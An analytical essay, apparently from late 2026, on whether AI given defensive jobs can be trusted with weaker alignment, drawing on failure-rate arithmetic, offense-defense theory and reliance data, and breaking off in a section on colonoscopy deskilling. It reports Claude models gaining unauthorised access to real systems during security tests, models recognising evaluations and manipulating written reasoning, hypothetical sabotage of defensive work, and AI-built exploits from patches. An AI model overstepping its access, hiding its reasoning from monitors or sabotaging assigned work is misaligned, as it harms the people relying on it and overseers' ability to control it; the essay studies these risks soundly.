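# Whether AI given defensive jobs needs weaker alignment than AI given offence-capable work

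## The claim and the background to it

Early transformative AI means the first AI systems that can change the economy, science or the balance of power on a large scale, before anyone has built AI far beyond human ability. An AI is aligned to the degree that it reliably tries to do what its overseers intend, including when nobody is watching and when the task puts it under pressure. Many people who plan for early transformative AI want to use it first for protective work, such as patching software, detecting network intruders, preparing for pandemics and watching other AIs for misconduct.

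Some of these planners also believe, or write as if they believed, that protective jobs can go to an AI whose alignment is more doubtful. On this view, an AI that patches a hospital's software can meet a lower standard than one that writes attack code for an army. The view has some appeal because a defender that fails seems to leave people roughly where they would have been without it, and because people can often check a patch or a vaccine design before they rely on it.

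The view also draws on the idea of a minimal target, which is that an AI need only be aligned enough for its job. It need not share human values in full or behave well in every situation anyone could devise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's best-known pessimists. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carried out one pivotal feat of superhuman engineering, provided the chance that it killed more than a billion people stayed below 50%. Few people would accept that much risk, but it is ordinary reasoning to take more risk in using an AI when the outlook without it is worse.

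### Plans to turn AI towards protection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in 2023 and returned to it in 2025. The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people relative to technologies that harm them. For Buterin, the "d" also stands for "decentralized" and "democratic". Carlsmith describes d/acc as one way of carrying out what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development in 2002. Buterin's concerns range from Covid to authoritarianism and cover many technologies that don't involve AI. D/acc is therefore a view about which technologies to build, and it leaves open how far to trust an AI that helps build them.

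Carlsmith's own proposal, "AI for AI safety", is narrower. It covers any strategy that relies on future AI labour to improve humanity's handling of the alignment problem, without assuming that human researchers must first make radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AIs speed up the development of more capable AIs. In the other, AIs that people can use safely help them develop the next ones safely, judge the risks, and hold back when necessary. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. Much of the work is defensive, such as proving that code is secure, looking for rogue AIs, blocking manipulation, and developing cheap diagnostics and better vaccine pipelines.

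Carlsmith calls the best time for all this the "sweet spot". In this zone of development, AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get that work out of them, but the restrictions people have put in place leave them no non-trivial chance of disempowering humanity. Past the sweet spot is a zone Carlsmith calls "spicy", where AIs could disempower humanity and people depend on their choosing not to. Carlsmith is unsure that the sweet spot exists. AIs might become dangerous before they become useful enough, or progress might pass through the zone too quickly for it to matter.

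The motives of AIs inside the sweet spot matter less, because these AIs lack the means to disempower humanity. This is an argument for tolerating weaker alignment, but it doesn't depend on the AI's job being defensive. It applies equally to an AI that patches software and one that designs advertisements, and an AI beyond the sweet spot is dangerous even in a defensive job. AIs inside the sweet spot could still do other harm, such as giving a hospital's records to a thief.

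Ajeya Cotra, until recently a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that something like this is already the companies' plan. The published plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing part in making later AI safe. Cotra thinks that once AI has automated most AI research, with perhaps twelve months left before uncontrollable superintelligence, society should move as much AI labour as it can from improving AI to protection, including alignment research, biodefence and patching critical systems before attackers find the holes. She would much rather those twelve months of progress took ten years or more. Her main fear is that the companies will not follow through, and that out of AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people, perhaps 100 would work on safety.

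Cotra also says that the people running the plan would not know at the outset whether their AIs were aligned. They would have to combine alignment methods with control techniques, which limit the damage an AI can do even if it is working against its overseers, until they felt able to rely on the AIs' output. If they never reached that point, they would have to either keep checking everything, which would slow the work, or stop checking and give the AIs the power to take over.

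In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives even more weight to the need for defence and draws a stricter conclusion about alignment. The essay, published in September, calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and Pachocki sees a narrow window in which to use the best of them to secure critical systems. He expects later threats to include agents with objectives of their own, and perhaps engineered pathogens. In response, he asks for "powerful, aligned AI for defense", some of it working against rogue agents in real time. Pachocki adds that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much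 longer.

The essay's distinction between goal alignment and value alignment explains why a defender might need so much alignment. For Pachocki, goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal set before it. Value alignment is whether it holds to principles and acts reasonably when its objectives conflict or when it meets unfamiliar or adversarial situations. A guard's goal is simple, but it may need value alignment too, because it routinely works in adversarial situations and cannot stop to ask what its instructions meant while responding to an attack in real time.

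### Who holds the claim, and in which form

None of these writers says outright that defensive work needs less alignment. Carlsmith and Cotra imply something close to it, because both would use AIs of uncertain alignment for protection. But both also acknowledge that an AI able to help meaningfully might be able to disempower humanity, in which case it would need to be substantially aligned before people could use it safely. Carlsmith lists this among his main objections to the whole strategy.

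The plainest statements of the claim come from AI safety research. A forum post by frmsaul (2026), *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, recommends giving AIs tasks with a numerical result that anyone can verify, and describes these as suitable for "even potentially untrusted AIs". Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, call their version of such work "comparatively safe to automate" because fixes are judged by an objective benchmark rather than by fallible humans. Both statements are about how easily work can be checked, which does not depend on whether the work is defensive. An exploit is just as easy to check, since it either opens the target machine or fails to.

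Rob Wiblin, interviewing Cotra for 80,000 Hours, came closer to the claim about defence. He suggested that aligning AI is perhaps the worst job to give an AI suspected of misalignment, and that it is much easier to see how AI could help with other problems, such as countermeasures to new weapons. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a misaligned AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have the same reason to do biodefence badly as to do alignment research badly, and that good defences of any kind would make a takeover harder. Wiblin then explained that this easier path was for people who already think alignment is on track to be solved. That is a different point, because it assumes the alignment that the claim says defensive work can do without.

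Cotra's reply is strong on motive but doesn't settle how much damage sabotage would do. A scheming AI may be as likely to sabotage a vaccine as a training method, but the harm need not be equal, because people can test the vaccine, while a bad training method could pass its flaw on to every later model.

The blanket version of the claim is that every defensive job needs less alignment than offence-capable work does. One counterexample would refute it, and candidates are easy to find. For example, a security agent with permission to change every machine at a power company could do what an attacker would want to do. The partial version is that some defensive jobs need less alignment. This is almost certainly true, since an AI that proofreads hand-washing leaflets needs very little, but it doesn't help identify which jobs those are.

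The feature version is that the need follows from features which defensive jobs often have and sometimes lack, such as limited harm on failure and output that people can check. Here "defensive" is at best a rule of thumb. An offence-capable job with all the right features would earn the same leniency, and a defensive job without them would earn none. Carlsmith's list of safety applications suggests why the label alone cannot carry the weight. It runs from disease surveillance to offensive hacking that shuts down dangerous AI projects, and on to the use of AI by militaries, which he singles out as one of the scariest items. (People disagree about what counts as defensive, too.)

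### The tolerable failure rate

Comparing jobs takes a common measure. Let p be the chance that the AI misbehaves in the job, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit of giving it the job over the next best way of getting the work done. The job is worth giving if

p × H < B

The tolerable failure rate, meaning the highest chance of misbehaviour at which the job is still worth giving, is therefore B/H. Suppose the benefit B is 10, measured in the same unit as the harm H. If H is 100, the job is worth giving as long as the chance of misbehaviour is no more than 10%. If H is 10,000, the limit is 0.1%.

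The formula is rough because it counts the full benefit even when the AI misbehaves. If misbehaviour also wipes out the benefit, the limit becomes B/(B + H), which is about 9.1% in the milder case and still almost exactly 0.1% in the severe one. More importantly, p covers the whole job. An agent that makes a thousand independent decisions, any of which could go badly wrong, meets a 0.1% limit only if each decision fails no more than about one time in a million.

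The tolerable failure rate depends as much on the benefit, B, as on the harm, H, and this supports Pachocki's argument. If hostile AIs make good defences ten times as valuable, the tolerable rate rises tenfold, so a world in more danger should accept less reliable defenders. But the argument is for much smarter models, which can usually do more damage when they misbehave. If H also rises tenfold, the tolerable rate doesn't change.

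The limit also determines how much evidence people need. Suppose an AI goes through a number of trials without once misbehaving. Simple statistics give the number of clean trials that would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as the limit:

| Harm if the AI misbehaves (H) | Tolerable failure rate with B = 10 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 10% | 29 |
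| 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Each trial has to represent the whole job. A tester can run 29 trials of a code-patching task in an afternoon, but nobody can run 2,995 trials that each involve guarding a power grid for a year.

### The alignment guarantees of late 2026

The table relies on the assumption that an AI behaves in a trial as it would in the job, which is in serious doubt in late 2026. An alignment guarantee is the evidence that an AI will behave as intended in a given job, and it is weak if based only on ordinary behaviour in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's evidence into fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers search for misbehaviour. OpenAI concedes that each approach has shortcomings.

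A clean record on alignment tests is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's misalignment tests put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0% misaligned, but according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had realised when it was in a test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave models chances to sabotage safety research and saw no spontaneous attempts from two of Anthropic's models, but every model it examined could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted to. In earlier work, UK AISI had built test environments whose surroundings mostly no longer revealed that they were tests, though the nature of the task still did. A model that can recognise a test when asked will not necessarily behave differently in one.

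Some tests also examine the wrong thing. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) objects that standard methods ask a bare language model to describe its values or its conduct in hypothetical scenarios, which may reveal little about how an agent acts in the world. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's pre-release tests also missed failures that staff met during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring the whole course of a task before it restored limited use. The model's persistence was part of the problem, because a model that keeps going has more chances to do something unwanted, and many defensive jobs require that persistence.

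In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration had let them onto the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

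If tests cannot settle the matter, overseers can watch the model as it works. Companies have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can depend on this less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they are much smarter without writing any of it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) raises the same concern about Anthropic's models, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team is now working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

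There has been little outside scrutiny of the companies' conclusions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Mythos Preview, argues that the company's assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. Three days after publication, Anthropic narrowed parts of the document, clarifying for instance that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrusted AI, has questioned how reliable the assessment was. It also holds that such assessments are not critical yet, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe on prior grounds. That is a reasonable defence of using these models today, but it depends on a low prior probability of catastrophe, which will not stay low as models improve. Later in the year METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed part of another Anthropic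 risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked solely from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a review on those terms tests the company's argument more than it tests the model.

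The deepest uncertainty is whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Pachocki describes two main methods for aligning models, each with a known weakness. The first is to reward aligned behaviour while the model learns to pursue goals, which works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. The second is to steer the model towards the aligned patterns it picked up from its original training text, but enough later training on very hard objectives can teach it to bend those patterns to reach the goal. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

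The results are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Kutasov and colleagues reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Training the models directly on cases like the test raised their scores on it but did not improve their results in separate audits. Chen and colleagues had AI agents develop fixes for ten known alignment failures, and the best fixes held up on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub, an Anthropic researcher who remains very worried about future systems, judges most current models to be pretty well aligned.

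For a job where a 10% failure rate is tolerable, this sort of evidence may well be enough, provided the work resembles what the developers tested. It cannot show that the failure rate is below 0.1% in a job where attackers choose the situations the AI faces, because they will look for the ones that training and testing missed.

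## What makes a job defensive

"Defensive" can serve as a rule of thumb only if people can tell which jobs it covers. On a common-sense definition, a defensive job is work meant to prevent, detect, withstand or repair harm that others cause. Offence-capable work requires or produces the means to do serious harm to others. Because the first definition depends on a job's purpose and the second on the means it involves, some jobs meet both, such as writing attack code to prove that a hospital's software needs fixing.

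Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme depends on distinguishing offensive from defensive technologies, but he concedes that any sorting of technologies into offensive, defensive and neutral will be imperfect. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, expects the sorting to be very tricky because most technologies are in some sense dual-use, meaning people can use them both to protect and to attack. Nielsen points out that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive.

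### Four criteria

There are at least four ways to decide whether a piece of work is defensive. One can look at its function (what the output does when it works as designed), the balance (whether the output makes attacking harder or easier relative to defending), whose assets it protects, or what its owner intends.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) recounts how diplomats argued over versions of these criteria at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The French foreign minister said that one could only ask about the intentions of the country that owned it. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even though no fine line could be drawn, practical people knew that some weapons lay well to one side.

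The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons matters to Jervis, a political scientist, because of what he called the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The dilemma would almost disappear if the weapons that protect a state could not also attack. Jervis treats whether the weapons can be told apart as a separate question from whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and combines the two into four possible worlds. The most dangerous is one where attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive arms from defensive ones, which is roughly how Europe's leaders saw things before 1914. The safest is one where defenders have the advantage and the arms can be told apart. He thinks most of history comes closest to a world where defenders have the advantage but the arms look alike, because the armies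 and mobile guns that back up a fortress can also support an attack.

Jervis's test is mainly about function. A purely defensive weapon can keep the enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. Forts, fixed guns and warning systems pass, and so does Russia's choice of a different railway gauge. Anti-aircraft missiles seem to pass because they have to wait for the enemy's planes, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. Even forts have offensive uses. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and they realised that France could no longer march into Germany.

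Keir Lieber's "Grasping the Technological Peace" (2000) disputes the idea that technologies lean towards offence or defence. It examines railways, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and concludes that technology can occasionally favour one or the other but that beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. That conclusion has little bearing on how far to trust an AI, but the case histories matter more. Damon Coletta, reviewing Lieber's later book *War and the Engineers* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that in case after case armies used new mobility for defence as well as offence. Coletta also objects that Lieber separates equipment from the organisation and doctrine that govern its use, which leaves out much of what made the German army's tanks so effective in 1940.

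Critics of the theory complained that the offense-defense balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann, who defend the theory, answered in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This ratio is a usable definition, but it describes a contest between two forces, so a single tank or missile doesn't have one, and neither does a job given to an AI.

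### Six cases

The table applies the four criteria to six cases.

| Case | Function | Balance | Whose assets | Owner's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Closes a flaw, and reveals it | Favours defenders once installed, attackers until then | Those of users who update | Usually protective |
| Missile defence | Destroys incoming missiles | Can make a first strike safer | The owner's | Hard for rivals to read |
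| Vaccine held by one side | Prevents a disease | Favours attack if the holder also has the pathogen | The holder's | Decisive |
| Mass surveillance | Detects people and what they do | Favours whoever controls it | The public's or the rulers' | Can change with the government |
| Formally verified public software library | Removes kinds of flaw | Favours defenders | Any user's | Matters little |
| Indoor air filtration | Removes pathogens from the air | Favours defenders | Those of everyone in the building | Matters little |

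Patching is the most awkward case because it is one of the first jobs planners want to give to AI. Anyone who compares a program's code before and after a patch can see what changed and work out what was wrong. So a patch removes the flaw from updated machines but makes it easier to find on the rest. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of AI agents and flaws in the Linux kernel, security fixes often take dozens of days to pass from the main version of Linux to the versions people run, and some take more than half a year.

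*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a patch helps an attacker. In each of 100 tasks, an AI agent received the old and patched versions of a real program in compiled form, without source code or a description of the flaw. The agent had to find an input that crashed only the old version, then break into a server running that version. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, found the flaw in 88% of tasks and built a working exploit in 20%. On a subset of 20 tasks, it exploited five with the patched version and two without it.

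A difference of three tasks is too small to estimate the size of the effect, but the agent's logs show how it arises. Sometimes the patch led the agent straight to an exploitable defect, and sometimes it made the agent drop a poor first idea and look for another flaw. The companies' safeguards were off in the main experiments, so the figures measure what the models can do without those safeguards.

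Anthropic's tests also suggest that defensive work can help attackers. In June Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox security patches without human help. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* adds that the first exploit came within an hour of the patch becoming available, 18 days before the Firefox release containing the fix. Building the exploit used to be the slow part. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. Attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, so an exploit in an hour does not mean a break-in in an hour. Even so, for those 18 days the patch gave attackers information and most users no protection, although its function, its author's intent and the assets it was meant to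 protect were all defensive.

The balance also depends on how much each side invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a contest over software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and removes D of them. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is

A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker is left with 9 that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none. Finding more flaws on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute the turning point to saturation. Early on, each side finds flaws the other has missed, but eventually the defender has found nearly all of them.

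If only the defender improves, from 50 to 90, while the attacker stays at 50, the same formula shows the attacker's usable flaws falling from 25 to 5. So the effect of a bug-finding AI on the balance depends on who else can run it. A tool that one hospital keeps to itself helps that hospital a little. If the same tool were on the open market, it could help attackers for years before it helped defenders. It could also help defenders sooner, since Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defence. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, so it leaves out the gap between publishing a fix and installing it, when the Firefox exploits would have worked.

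On their account, missile defence does not saturate at all. They use a standard formula for a ship defending itself with interceptors, in which each interceptor has a fixed chance of stopping its missile. If that chance is one half and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits, and 100 against 100 produce 50. A solid wall of interceptors might reverse this trend, but they doubt that one is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

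Nuclear weapons make it harder to say which jobs are defensive. Each nuclear power refrains from attacking partly because the other could retaliate against its cities. A state whose cities were safe could strike first, so Jervis writes that the offensive weapons "are those that provide defense". For this reason, some arms controllers opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile silos, where they protect the ability to retaliate. An engineer or an AI could work on the same interceptor for either site. Good intent is not enough to make a job defensive either. Jervis observes that a state sure of its own restraint is likely to assume that others will not feel threatened by its defences.

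A vaccine that one side keeps for itself raises a similar problem. Nielsen considers a group that kills people by withholding a vaccine from them, and thinks the vaccine is obviously not offensive. That seems right, since the people without it are no worse off than if nobody had invented it. But suppose the group also has the pathogen. The vaccine then lets it release the disease without killing its own members, much as a shield over cities lets a state launch its missiles. If everyone had the vaccine, the pathogen would lose most of its value as a weapon. The design work is the same whether the vaccine will be shared or withheld, and an AI doing that work might have no way to know which would happen.

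The cameras and software used for mass surveillance can find a bomber before an attack, but they can also find the people who went to a demonstration. Buterin fears that a government will let protests go ahead and then quietly pursue the participants. Whoever runs such a system must decide what counts as a threat, so its function alone cannot show whom it defends. Nielsen suggests asking whose interest a technology serves, which is often clearer, but admits that people can mislead others while sincerely believing it is for those others' good. Intent is also hard to verify from outside. Blagden (2021) writes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that offensive realists, one school of international relations, think trying to infer a state's intentions from its choice of arms is doomed to fail.

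### Goods that protect everyone

The last two cases in the table, formal verification and air filtration, do better. Formal verification means using a computer to check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A public library of verified code, say for encrypting messages, would give any programmer components free of certain kinds of flaw. Air filtration lowers the amount of virus people breathe in, whether or not the virus came from a laboratory. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, a newsletter issue on Buterin's proposal, lists cleaner air, provably secure software, vaccines, and more resilient food and energy supplies among the defensive technologies he favours.

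These goods meet every criterion because they protect whoever uses them and give nobody a special advantage. They come as close as anything does to being inherently defensive. A good needs more than openness to qualify, since patches are usually public and still expose people who install them late. Its protection must also reach people at about the same time, and its publication must not point to a weakness that others still have. Air filters easily meet the second condition. A verified library may not if it replaces an older one, since comparing the two could reveal flaws in programs that still use the old version.

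Attackers can use shared defences too. Jervis notes that criminals can wear bulletproof vests just as policemen can, and a criminal gang could build its servers from verified code to make them harder for the police to break into. How much this matters depends on how much the gang's victims relied on the police being able to break in. Nuclear deterrence is the extreme case, because each side's safety depends on the other's vulnerability. For most software and most buildings, people gain far more from their own protection than they lose from their enemies having it too.

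Filtration could still help an attacker if uptake were uneven. A group planning to release an airborne pathogen could filter its own buildings first, even without a monopoly on filters. But filters would protect its members only indoors and only in part, much less well than a vaccine would. A more practical danger is that an AI running a large building's ventilation could turn the filters off. That job gives the AI power over the occupants, whereas an AI that designs a filter produces a device that other people can measure.

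### A defensive job and a defence-only system

A defensive job can be assigned to a system that is able to attack. A defence-only system, by contrast, could not attack even if it tried. Jervis's forts are defence-only because they cannot move. A simple program that compares files with a list of known viruses and raises an alarm comes close, since it can only raise alarms or fail to raise them.

General AI models can do both defensive and offensive work. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws in Firefox and thousands of severe ones across more than 1,000 open-source projects, all of it useful to defenders. The same model also built exploits for Firefox. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was a main reason why Anthropic released it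 through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, instead of to everyone. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes the recipients as a limited group of critical industry partners and open-source developers. Choosing trustworthy users reduces the risk that someone will misuse the model, but it doesn't change what the model can do and offers little protection if the model itself misbehaves.

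If a defensive model has offensive abilities, whether or not it needs them, developers can make it safer to use in two ways. First, they can train it to refuse harmful requests or filter its output. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic's public models produced working exploits once the company switched their safeguards off, so the safeguards had not removed the ability. Second, developers can restrict the model's access. A model that reads code in a sealed environment and can only submit patches for people to review has very few ways to attack anyone, however skilled it is.

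That arrangement is much nearer to a fort, but the AI is immobile only as long as its confinement holds. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, a misconfiguration let models reach the internet during a security exercise. Confinement also gets in the way of the job, because an AI that responds to intrusions has to log in to machines, stop programs and cut connections quickly. Each permission makes it a better guard but also gives it more of the mobility that Jervis's forts lack.

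Coletta's complaint about Lieber applies here too. The model is only the equipment, while its permissions, instructions and overseers are the organisation and doctrine, and they determine much of the harm it can do. The harm H in the formula for the tolerable failure rate therefore has to cover everything the system could do with the access its job gives it, including things nobody assigned. Two systems that both detect intrusions at a power company can have very different values of H if one can only send alerts and the other can change the controls.

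### What follows for the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that every defensive job needs less alignment than offence-capable work. If intent decides what is defensive, this implies that an AI needs less alignment whenever its owner means well, but the owner's intentions are unrelated to the damage the AI itself could do. If function decides, the claim covers both the patch and the city missile shield. Some defensive jobs are also offence-capable, so the claim would imply that they need less alignment than themselves, which is impossible.

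A supporter could answer by reserving the word "defensive" for jobs that pass all four criteria. The claim that defensive jobs need weaker alignment would then be more plausible, but it would cover designing air filters and verifying public code, and leave out most of the work planners want AI to do, including patching and responding to intrusions. It still might not be true, because a job can pass all four criteria and do great harm when it goes wrong. For example, a hidden flaw in a widely used software library would expose all its users.

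Some jobs can still be classed as defensive, and work on shared goods provides the best examples, but a job's classification can change. Designing vaccines for a worldwide programme may no longer count as defensive if one government takes over the programme and closes it to others, even though the AI's daily work stays the same. Someone therefore has to keep checking the job's setting as well as the AI.

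The feature version doesn't need the label, so it loses least. But context also enters into the features themselves, and in two separate ways. Some harm comes from the AI misbehaving, and that belongs in H. Other harm comes from the AI doing exactly what people asked, as when a correct patch leads attackers to machines that lack it. A perfectly aligned AI would cause that harm too, so stronger evidence of alignment does nothing to prevent it. It counts against the benefit B instead, at least where the alternative was to publish no patch at all. (If a human programmer would have published the same patch anyway, the leak makes no difference to the choice between them.)

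Suppose a patching job has a benefit of 10 before accounting for the leak, and H is 1,000. The tolerable failure rate is then 1%. If the leak reduces the benefit to 6, the tolerable rate falls to 0.6%. Faster installation would restore some of the benefit without any change to the AI. If the AI also decides when to publish, its conduct affects how much harm the leak does, because a misaligned AI could release a correct patch to the public code weeks before users could install it.

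## The argument that a failed defender does limited harm

The tolerable failure rate rises as the harm H from misbehaviour falls, and the most natural reason for trusting AI with defensive work is that H looks small there. A smoke alarm with a dead battery does not start fires, and an AI that fails to notice an intruder did not let the intruder in. Written out in premises, the argument is:

1. If a defender fails, the people it protects are where they would have been without it.
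2. The defender has no means of making them worse off than that.
3. So the worst case is the undefended state.

If this is right, H is zero and the limit B/(B + H) is 100%. Any benefit would then justify giving the job to an AI, however doubtful its alignment.

### The argument at its strongest

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of a serious breach. It installs an AI that reads the network logs and raises an alarm when it detects an intruder, and the firm changes nothing else. If the AI catches nine in ten of the intrusions that would otherwise succeed, the chance falls to 1%. If it catches none, because it is broken or secretly favours the intruders, the chance is still 10%, and the firm has lost only the price of the software. An AI that writes attack code has no such limit, because its code can cause harm that would not have happened without the AI.

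The argument also doesn't require evidence about the AI's goals, which is the kind developers find hardest to produce. Many real tools seem to fit it. Some clinics use software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. When the software misses a growth, the doctor still has the same picture to look at. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it.

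The premise about means holds for tools like these, which can only raise an alarm or stay silent, though enough false alarms will teach staff to ignore real ones. The premise does not hold for an agent that can change the machines it guards, because such an agent can do harm by acting. The argument therefore applies, at most, to defenders that can do serious harm only by failing to do or report something.

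### Reliance

Even for those defenders, the premise about where people would have been is ambiguous. It could mean their position before the defender arrived, or their position today if the defender disappeared. The two are the same only if people have changed nothing in response to the defender. They usually do make changes, since saving labour is a large part of why they buy a defender. Reliance is how far they have reduced their other protections because of it.

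Suppose the firm cuts its security staff after the AI arrives, so that its yearly chance of a breach without the AI would now be 30%. Let m be the share of serious attacks that the AI misses, where a serious attack is one that would succeed if the AI were not there. The chance of a breach is then 30% × m. The firm is worse off than before it bought the AI if

0.30 × m > 0.10

which means m is above 10/30, or a third.

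| Serious attacks the AI misses | Yearly chance of a breach, staff kept | Yearly chance of a breach, staff cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 33% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% |

The B/(B + H) limit applies here too. The firm is 10 points better off than under its old arrangements when the AI stops a serious attack and 20 points worse off when it misses one, so the firm breaks even if the AI misses 10/(10 + 20), or a third, of serious attacks. More generally, the break-even miss rate is the old undefended risk divided by the new one. If the cuts had raised the undefended risk to 50%, the AI could miss only a fifth of serious attacks.

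The firm also saves on salaries. If a breach costs $10 million and the cuts save $500,000 a year, the firm breaks even with an AI that misses half of serious attacks. But the firm keeps the savings and the customers whose records leak bear much of the loss, so it will tolerate more failures than they would.

A limit of one third is still lenient. Suppose the AI would miss 5% of serious attacks if it were loyal and all of them if it were disloyal. Ignoring the savings, the firm would break even at about a 30% chance of disloyalty, far above the 0.1% that a very harmful job would require. Moderate reliance therefore weakens the argument for leniency but doesn't defeat it.

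H should include only the part of the rise in undefended risk, to 30%, that the firm caused by relying on the AI. If attackers have improved, perhaps with AI of their own, the firm would face 30% even with all its old staff. An AI that misses everything then leaves the firm no worse off than it would otherwise have been, and H is zero again. Pachocki describes this sort of world. The two causes will often be hard to separate, and a firm that has cut its staff has a reason to blame the attackers.

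The argument is weakest when people take on a danger only because a defender is in place. A company that would never run a powerful, untrusted model unsupervised may run it once another AI is monitoring it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the model attempts something disastrous, and the monitor misses one attempt in ten. The company's yearly risk of a disaster caused by the model rises from zero to 0.5%, and any miss rate above zero would have raised it. The model's work may still be worth the risk, but the company has to show that by weighing one against the other. It cannot argue that a failed monitor would leave things as they were, because it would not have run the model without the monitor.

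### Evidence that people lean on AI

The 30% figure for the firm is hypothetical. Staff cuts are easy to count, but the remaining staff may also protect the firm less well than before. Researchers distinguish automation complacency, which is watching less closely while a machine is working, from deskilling, which is doing the task worse when the machine is off.

Colonoscopy provides some of the best measurements, because the share of examinations in which a doctor finds an adenoma is an accepted indicator of quality. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without it in the three months before and the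 three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

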